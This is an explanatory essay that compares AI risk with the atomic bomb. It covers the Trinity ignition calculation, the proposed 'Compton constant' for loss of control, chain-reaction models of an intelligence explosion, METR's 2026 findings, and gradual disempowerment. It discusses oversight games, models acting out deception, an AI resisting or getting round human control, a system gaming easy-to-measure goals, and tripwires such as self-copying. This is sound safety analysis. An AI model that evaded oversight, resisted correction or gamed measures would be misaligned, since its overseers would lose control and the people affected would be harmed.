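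People in AI safety cite the episode as a model of good practice, in which scientists calculated the risk before they ran the test. The physicists did calculate, though they calculated something other than a risk. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the method through a report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Fusing nitrogen heats the air, and the hot air loses energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The report compared the two rates:

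$$\text{safety factor} = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy production}}$$

A fire can spread only if this factor falls below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men assumed that they fused about as readily as their size allowed. Even with that assumption, the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan prints, puts its lowest value at about 1.6, at temperatures far beyond what any weapon then under consideration could reach.

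Teller and his co-authors wrote the report in 1946, a year after Trinity. Before the test, the project relied on earlier calculations by Konopinski and by Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. The report called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a proper experimental basis. Experimenters at Oak Ridge did not measure the fusion rates until the 1950s, when they found them lower than the report had assumed.

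It gave no odds. The famous odds come from a magazine interview Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, and writers report them differently. In Horgan's account, Compton approved the test after calculating a chance slightly below one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives three in a million as a limit Compton set in advance. A third version, three in 100,000, is ninety times Horgan's figure. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

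Bethe also called the idea "absolute nonsense" in that 1991 conversation. He had been more patient in the March 1946 Bulletin, where he described the public's concern as "very well taken" and in need of detailed examination (Bethe, 1946). Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much worry there had been.

Ord still thinks the check was inadequate. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists badly wanted the answer to be no. He also points to Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test that exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. If they could make that mistake with more time and knowledge, he argues, nobody could put the chance of a serious error in 1945 below 1 per cent. He would have liked a second team to work on the problem separately, and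 a third to make the best case for stopping.

*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the physicists on the grounds that they did the calculations and reviewed them together. Their pessimistic assumptions also support this defence, because they covered much of what nobody had measured. But pessimism about a known reaction doesn't protect against one that nobody has thought of, as happened at Castle Bravo. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the 1946 report left out a reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon, though it happened to pose no danger of fire.

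### A Compton constant for AI

Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release very powerful systems. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported his appeal and his own result, a 90 per cent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), he and three MIT colleagues set out the proposal, define the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, and admit that the story behind the name is apocryphal.

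The researchers had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in games, and suggest that success rates from more realistic tests could be used to estimate the constant. The weaker models often lost, which may be where Tegmark's 90 per cent comes from, but the paper gives no value for the constant. It quotes Amodei's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's of almost zero.

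The authors also consider what happens if the danger recurs. If *p* is the chance of losing control each time, *τ* the interval between occasions, and any loss is permanent, the chance of still being in control after time *t* is

$$P(t) = (1-p)^{t/\tau}$$

If there is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe once a year, the chance of avoiding one falls to one half after about six and a half years. When the risk on each occasion is small, halving the number of dangerous occasions helps about as much as halving the risk of each. This model of repeated risk is a real improvement on the Trinity story, which has a single test with a single outcome, although the model still includes only sudden losses.

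It is unclear whether anyone can find *p*. The ignition problem had one mechanism, and physicists understood it well enough to settle the question with a worst-case assumption. No comparable law connects an AI system's abilities to its chance of escaping control. Someone would have to list the ways it might escape, and a capable system could find others. The system might also behave differently in a game than it would with real power, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their models acted out deception only because a prompt told them to.

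A company can measure how often a particular monitor catches a particular model at a particular kind of misbehaviour. A bad result would be a good reason to stop, but a good one would cover only the tests that somebody had thought of. Turning that result into a single probability for the whole future would mostly make a personal judgement look like physics.

Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not settle who may accept it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing the whole family in the back. The family can at least refuse. Ord similarly objects that in 1945 a handful of scientists from one country decided for everybody that their checking was good enough.

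### Caution, or building first

Many of the physicists worked on the bomb because they feared Hitler might get it first. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German had probably had it too. Ord considers this reasonable given what they knew. Einstein came to regret his letter to Roosevelt and said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail. Most of the scientists kept working after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the Trinity test.

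AI researchers can give the same reason today, with a rival company or China in place of Germany. Some take it directly from Rhodes. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that pauses in AI development would probably make no long-term difference. It claims that without the Manhattan Project, several countries would have built the bomb a few years later, at about the same time. Even if that is true, the delay would have mattered to the people of Hiroshima, because it would have kept the bomb out of the Second World War.

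Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI and once worked at Los Alamos, spoke to AI workers before a private screening of *Oppenheimer*. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023), he recalls meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. Nielsen asked why anyone who believed that would work there, and the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Others gave him more careful justifications, which sometimes seemed sincere and too often seemed self-serving. He suggested trying to understand how the bomb's makers had reasoned before judging them, and admitted that he didn't yet know which choice to recommend.

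His examples include Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, who passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, so he was not presenting them all as heroes. A reader who replied to a LessWrong linkpost of the talk was harsher, writing that most people on the project could guess the consequences well enough, and that those who wanted to continue told themselves nobody could really know. But Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, after he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. A neural-network researcher wrote in Scientific American that Rotblat's words about the project are an "eerily accurate description" of the prevailing attitude in AI research.

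Outsiders are less impressed by the comparison. An essay for the Social Science Research Council counts "AI doomers" among the many people who have predicted the end of the world, and cites Wikipedia's list of more than 200 predicted dates. Rhodes himself told Anthropic's book club that he sees a moral panic like those over coal and the motor car, and that he expects society to develop laws and customs around AI slowly, as it has with other technologies.

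A long record of failed prophecies is a fair reason to be suspicious of warnings about AI, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Szilard also foresaw a weapon of unheard-of power, and he had a mechanism that other physicists could check. That is surely part of why worried AI researchers compare themselves with him rather than with the prophets. Controls on nuclear weapons grew slowly, and Nielsen remarks that the weapons have existed for less than one long human life, which is too short a time to call deterrence a success.

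The comparison also raises the question of how much the atomic scientists could decide. Szilard had the most influence in 1939, when he could still telephone the people who had the important results. By 1945 he was circulating a petition that asked the government to give Japan a chance to surrender. According to the Nuclear Museum, many scientists at Oak Ridge signed it before the military stopped it there, arguing that a petition about using the bomb revealed that the bomb existed. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), which Erik Torenberg wrote for a venture capital firm, opens with the film *Oppenheimer*'s version of a meeting after the bombings, in which President Truman tells a guilt-stricken Oppenheimer that people care who dropped the bomb, not who built it.

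The heads of AI companies, by contrast, employ the scientists, raise the money and decide when to release a system, subject to whatever limits governments impose. Amodei sympathizes with Szilard, but his job is more like that of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Physics Today recounts that Groves once wanted to lock Szilard up.

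## Does the chain reaction show that AI progress will be sudden?

Some writers expect AI progress to accelerate like a nuclear chain reaction once AI helps to build better AI. Alan Turing compared minds with nuclear reactors as early as 1950, though he didn't think the comparison proved anything.

### Turing's pile and Good's explosion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea responds a little and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds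 were "subcritical", because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds respond with a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical".

Turing admitted that such comparisons were not convincing arguments and called them "recitations tending to produce belief". His question also had little to do with the speed of AI progress. The pile in his comparison stands for a single mind in which ideas multiply, and a machine with such a mind may still be unable to build a better one.

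I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, added that step in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better ones and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned that certainty.

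I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion didn't specify how much better each new machine would be, or how long it would take to build. If each generation managed only half the improvement of the one before, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which says that a given increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's argument needs something like this to be true for many generations in a row.

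### Twenty-eight minutes in Chicago

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI, took up the reactor comparison in a November 2008 blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. His example was the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

Whether the pile could sustain a chain reaction depended on its multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Adding uranium raised *k* because each neutron had more chances to hit an atom before it escaped. Rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowered it. Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, his team drew out the last rod in small steps, and each time the neutron count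 rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep rising.

The arithmetic explains both kinds of behaviour. A few uranium atoms always split unprompted, so the pile has a constant trickle of stray neutrons. While *k* is below 1, each of them starts a chain that dwindles, with a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

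neutrons. That makes 100 neutrons when *k* is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The plateau gets higher and higher as *k* approaches 1, which gives ample warning to anyone who knows the formula. Above 1 there is no plateau, and after *n* generations the number of neutrons is

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n$$

Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, so the number of neutrons took about 1,156 generations (ln 2 / ln 1.0006) to double. Doubling took two minutes, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

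Fission releases most neutrons at once, and these are called prompt neutrons. About 0.6 per cent come later, as fragments of the split atoms decay. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they arrived. Yudkowsky calculates that if *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The 16,000-fold growth that took Fermi 28 minutes would then have taken 1.4 seconds. In a bomb, *k* is around 2.3, and the same growth takes about twelve generations.

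So *k* determines whether the reaction grows, but whether there is time to push the rod back in also depends on the length of a generation. The pile took two minutes to double at the end, just as it had at the start. Money in a savings account grows by the same rule, so this kind of growth need not be explosive.

### From neutrons to intelligence

Yudkowsky told the story in 2008 to show that a regular, repetitive process can still cross a threshold. Someone who judged only by experience would have expected a pile with 57 layers to behave much like one with 56. He called the comparison with AI "inexact" because a pile repeats the same step, whereas nobody can apply the same improvement to the same piece of software twice, so a self-improving AI has to keep inventing new ones. He still thought one could ask, in rough terms, how many further improvements each improvement sets off.

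In 2013 he described three possible answers. In the first, *k* is below 1 and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each further step, so an AI that reinvests its gains soon makes almost no further progress. A million copies of a brilliant mathematician would then achieve only a little more than one copy would, and life would go on much as before.

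If *k* is slightly above 1, AI adds to economic growth as earlier inventions did. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades because people reinvest what they discover, and machines would gradually take over this work. Growth would become much faster, but people would have some chance to react.

Yudkowsky based his case for a *k* far above 1 on human evolution. Our ancestors' brains kept improving without each step taking ten times as long as the last. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its software, or buy or steal more computers. He called such an AI "prompt critical" because it could reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

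The report states in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that "no argument by analogy is intended", and it keeps to this. It uses the pile to explain what the three cases mean, and takes its reasons for believing any of them from computer science, economics and evolution. This is the right way to use the pile by Mary Hesse's test, which requires a shared cause for an argument by analogy. Readers who remember only the pile will probably treat it as more than an explanation, because the story has an exact number, a famous physicist and a confident prediction that came true.

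One of the blog's readers, Tyrrell, pointed out at the time that Fermi was right because he had an exact model, and that in the argument about AI the person offering a model was Yudkowsky's opponent. Another reader, Chris Hibbert, replied that the opponent had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet produced any mathematics.

### Hanson's objections

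Yudkowsky's opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange, in which "foom" means AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve each other for a while, he wrote, but no more than three such episodes in history had lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy.

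Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to make better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He also argued that information leaks, so competitors copy whoever is ahead.

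Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a project's output becomes its own input. This is a fairly good reply to the Engelbart example. A mouse helps programmers, but they think no faster than before, and people still had to make every improvement. An AI that does research would replace the human thinking that Engelbart could not improve.

The chain reaction is a weaker answer to Hanson's points about small insights and leaks, which concern the main disagreement, whether one project can leave all the others behind. In work from 1998, Hanson had himself predicted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in between a month and a year, which almost anyone else would call sudden. But his model has no single AI that takes over, and no single moment when it happens.

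The historical record partly supports Hanson. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies, and nuclear weapons were an outlier in its study. An outlier shows that big jumps can happen, but it's a poor guide to what usually happens. The jump in weapons' power came from the energy source, since fission releases far more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives do. The research behind the bomb did not feed on itself as a chain reaction does, and it took twelve years to get from Szilard's idea to the first test.

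### The pile retold

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares returned to Fermi in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of its online supplement, is more about understanding than speed. The pile had no containment building and stood in the middle of a major city. Young school dropouts stacked the bricks while they waited to be drafted. The supplement argues that nothing went wrong because Fermi knew the rules in advance, including how narrow his margin was. With *k* about 0.65 per cent higher, the prompt neutrons could have sustained the reaction by themselves. The supplement argues that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood the pile.

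An invented dialogue follows, in which people are stacking the bricks without anyone like Fermi. One character says the pile must be safe because every such process eventually reaches a limit. The other replies that a limit doesn't make something safe, since a bullet's speed has a limit too.

That is a good reply to anyone who takes comfort from the mere existence of limits. But readers of the dialogue already know that uranium has a threshold beyond which disaster follows, while people disagree about whether AI has one. Uranium's narrow margin comes from its delayed neutrons, and the supplement identifies nothing in AI that would produce a similar margin. Ignorance of how AI works is a reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that change will be sudden, because people who don't know the mechanism can't tell how fast it will act.

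### What replaces *k*

Fermi could measure *k* because neutrons are all alike, but discoveries differ, so recent models of an intelligence explosion use quantities that economists can estimate, at least roughly. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output.

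Suppose the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of all the research effort so far brings *r* doublings in the efficiency of AI software. Every time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last, but twice as many researchers are working on it. The times that two successive doublings take therefore have the ratio

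$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, as in Fermi's pile. Doublings get faster only if *r* is above 1, which is a stricter condition than *k* above 1, because that guarantees only steady exponential growth. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both Yudkowsky's fizzle and his explosion. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the one before. At 3.6 it takes 39 per cent less time, and at 0.4 it takes almost three times as long as the one before.

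AI could speed up its own development by improving its software, designing better chips, or running the mines and factories used to make them. Forethought's rough estimates for each of these three feedback loops alone are as follows.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillion-fold |
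| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print chips | 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The feedback loop most likely to accelerate is the slowest to start, and the one that could start soonest has only an even chance of accelerating. These odds don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

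Ord (2026) gives delays even more weight in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Economists' equations usually assume that AI improves continuously, but a better system can't help build the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term he borrows partly from nuclear physics, and shows how much depends on it.

Some models of AI progress contain a date at which ability becomes infinite. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. After four years, the speed is infinite. Ord proves that this can happen only if the time each generation of improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. If generations have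 any minimum length, ability can't become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvement per generation.

The result is informative about the years before the model breaks down, even though nobody expects infinite intelligence. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. An AI agent can redesign the software around its own model in seconds, but the gains from that alone would probably soon run out. Designing the training of a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. These waits resemble the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile. Ord finds it plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally flatten out.

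Other bottlenecks could stop acceleration earlier. New ideas tend to get harder to find, and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Most ideas in AI need testing on large numbers of chips, so extra researchers may have to wait for computers. AI is also easiest to train on problems whose answers a computer can check, which excludes much of researchers' work.

Measuring AI progress also poses a problem that Fermi did not face. Ord argues that because intelligence has no natural unit, the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on the measure. Chess programs, for example, have improved by a roughly constant amount each year on the usual rating scale, but their progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

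### The pace in 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times with the choice of analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

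Some forecasters drew dramatic conclusions within days. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

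The main question is whether the acceleration compounds. A single doubling of pace doesn't settle this, because a one-time gain from a better tool would look the same at first. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first step and only slightly more confident about the third. He thinks a twofold speed-up without a matching increase in chips rules out one objection to the second step, that extra labour is nearly useless without more chips, although a chip shortage could still slow progress later. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is more likely than he had thought, but "far from inevitable".

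Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complicated work.

METR's time horizon, the most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it doubled every four months on METR's original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reruns the analysis with more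 realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3.

This progress is very fast and fairly regular. The doubling time is roughly constant, as it was on Fermi's chart, so the trend by itself is no sign of acceleration. Ord adds that a time horizon is a poor gauge of an intelligence explosion, since a model could complete every task on METR's list and still lack abilities that the list doesn't test.

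METR has begun to look for some of these. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with figures from inside the companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, he finds that the task lengths estimated from the trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected because real work is messier than a benchmark, but one this large makes the chart an unreliable forecast of what AI will do in an office.

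Parts of Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario already look wrong, because in it AI never became worth using for most skilled work. The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between his other two scenarios, and it may not for some time. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether those times are getting shorter.

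### Fast progress and the loss of control

A sudden catastrophe requires both a rapid increase in AI's capabilities and a loss of human control, and the pile is even less useful for understanding the loss of control. Yudkowsky himself noted that when someone pushes a cadmium rod into a heap of uranium, the bricks don't try to push it back out. An AI with its own goals might resist human control or find a way around it. This makes AI more dangerous than the pile in one respect, but the danger comes from the AI's goals and what it has access to, so it would exist at any speed of progress. Yudkowsky adds that even a very fast take-off could turn out well if the AI had the right goals.

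METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

People could also lose control suddenly while AI progress is slow. The computer in *Colossus* took over quickly because a president had given it control of the missiles, and it didn't have to redesign itself first. If companies and governments hand AI one task after another, people could lose influence gradually even while AI improves very fast. Forethought also warns that an explosion in software alone might concentrate power in one country or even one company, with the AI doing exactly what its owners ask.

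Speed still makes all of these harder to prevent. Ord expects faster research to increase AI's abilities sooner than it improves safety work, public debate or the law. Bigger jumps between one model and the next would leave fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A single AI with bad goals could also corrupt every later system it helped to build. These problems could arise even if progress didn't keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a government would have to deal with forty years' worth of progress in a four-year term.

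## Why does gradual disempowerment fit the nuclear picture badly?

A nuclear weapon hurts people by destroying things they need, whereas in gradual disempowerment people lose out because nobody needs them any more. Kulveit and colleagues set out this argument in January 2025, and no step in it requires an AI system to disobey its owner.

### How people could lose influence

Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also simply by being necessary to them. A coffee company, for example, has to pay farmers, drivers and baristas, who can then afford to buy coffee. Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being necessary protects people more than voting or shopping does, and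 that people overlook this protection because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

AI could remove this protection. Earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving and arithmetic and left people the more complicated work around them, but AI that handles nearly all thinking would leave people little to move on to. A company that kept people checking every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Employers also pay taxes and obey minimum-wage laws when they hire a person, but face few such costs when they use AI. Students and companies then stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to do without. Wages are a poor warning of this. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

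Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs and customs spread only if people passed them on, so the ones that ruined their communities tended to disappear along with those communities. AI can now write, recommend and repeat cultural material by itself. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, reporters wrote about them, and the texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now get other companies' models to adopt the same character. Sydney did little harm, but it's an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

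States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing troops, and even a dictator has to worry that the police may refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that check on rulers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence the economy, government and public opinion have on each other can work against people as well as for them, so we can't count on a healthy government to correct a bad economy, or on public opinion to correct a bad government. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. When a government supports people who have lost their wages, it gains a hold over them.

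### A state that stops living on wages

This could happen without anyone becoming poorer, as in this invented example. Suppose a country taxes wages and profits at 25 per cent. AI then more than doubles its economy while wages fall by two-thirds. The amounts are in billions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits, mostly of AI firms in the later year | 400 | 2,000 |
| Tax on wages | 150 | 50 |
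| Tax on profits | 100 | 500 |
| Total revenue | 250 | 550 |
| Share of revenue lost if wages fall by a fifth | 12% | 2% |
| Share of revenue lost if profits fall by a fifth | 8% | 18% |

Workers used to take home 450 billion a year after tax and now take home 150 billion. The government pays them the missing 300 billion and still has 250 billion for everything else, as before, so households have the same money and public services.

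But households now have much less bargaining power. In the past, if a government let its schools decay until wages fell by a fifth, it lost an eighth of its revenue. Now it would lose very little. If AI firms threaten to move a fifth of their business abroad, almost a fifth of the revenue is at stake. Two-thirds of household income now comes from payments that the government can reduce. People can still vote, but a party that wants to defy the AI firms has to explain how it would fund those payments without the firms' taxes.

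Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to states funded by oil, where rulers have less reason to listen to citizens whose taxes they don't need. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it also still needs its citizens to work.

The paper calls this relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but make fewer and fewer decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford basic goods, even though the economy is still growing. Humanity could go extinct this way without any attack.

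### Whimpers, bangs and accumulated damage

The idea is older than the current AI boom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted the ways humanity could lose its future, and called sudden disasters "bangs". His bangs include nuclear war and a badly programmed superintelligence. "Whimpers" are futures in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. Bostrom was thinking of evolution over very long periods, so his whimpers are more remote than anything Kulveit and colleagues describe. But he already saw that choices made soon might settle the outcome, and that the only practical way to avoid a whimper might be to keep it from starting.

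In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a gradual loss of control much closer to the present. He rejected the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise, and started from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it, and a system trained to reduce reports will find both. In his scenario, people notice such problems and choose better measures for a while, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for people to work out without AI. Christiano doubted there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer.

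Kasirzadeh turned the contrast into two hypotheses. Decisive risk comes suddenly, from a single superintelligent system. In accumulative risk, many AI systems do limited damage in different parts of society, and the damage adds up until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos have ruined public debate, automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

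Kasirzadeh presents the conventional view by quoting Toby Ord, who writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed. Ord could also be read as describing the moment when humanity's fate is settled, which could happen quietly, on the last day when people could still have taken back control. Elsewhere, Ord contrasts the sudden danger of nuclear weapons with the gradual danger of climate change. Kasirzadeh complains that nobody had drawn the same distinction for existential risks from AI.

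Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment both develop slowly, but they end differently. Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario requires a trigger and ends in an unmistakable collapse. In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, people may never see a trigger or a collapse.

### A nuclear strike and a slow loss, compared

The differences are clearest when the comparison is with a single nuclear strike, which is what most people picture.

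| | Nuclear strike | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | Known to the minute | None, though historians might later agree on a decade |
| Person who decides | A head of state, through a short chain of officers | Millions of managers, officials, voters and customers, each making small choices |
| Device | A warhead, which takes rare materials and large, recognisable factories to make | Ordinary AI products that people find useful |
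| Visible damage | Ruined cities and mass death | Possibly none for years, while incomes and services improve |
| Warning sign | Missiles on radar, forces on alert | Slow changes in statistics, such as the share of revenue that comes from wages |
| Possible remedy | Deterrence and arms control beforehand, and a few minutes in which someone can still hold back | Human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic institutions, while people still have the leverage to demand them |

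Gradual disempowerment could still happen quickly by historical standards. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand over the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Unlike a nuclear strike, this outcome would take many separate decisions, each of which would look reasonable.

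People who plan for sudden disasters often set a threshold of AI ability at which extra precautions begin, such as Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These thresholds suit dangers that come from what a single model can do, but disempowerment depends on how much people have handed over to AI. A mediocre model in every office could therefore matter more than a brilliant one in a laboratory. A government could set thresholds for society as a whole, such as a minimum share of revenue from wages. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding it among the open research problems. An arbitrary limit may still be better than none, as with speed limits. But once a number has consequences, companies and officials have a reason to manipulate it, which is the problem Christiano raised.

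Tripwires, which are alarms that go off when a system does something forbidden, such as copying itself to an outside computer, can miss gradual disempowerment because every system may be doing exactly what its owner asked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that armed forces could lose control in steps too subtle to notice until commanders have already given up their authority. It suggests following the same institutions over many years and looking for trends, much as doctors study a chronic disease.

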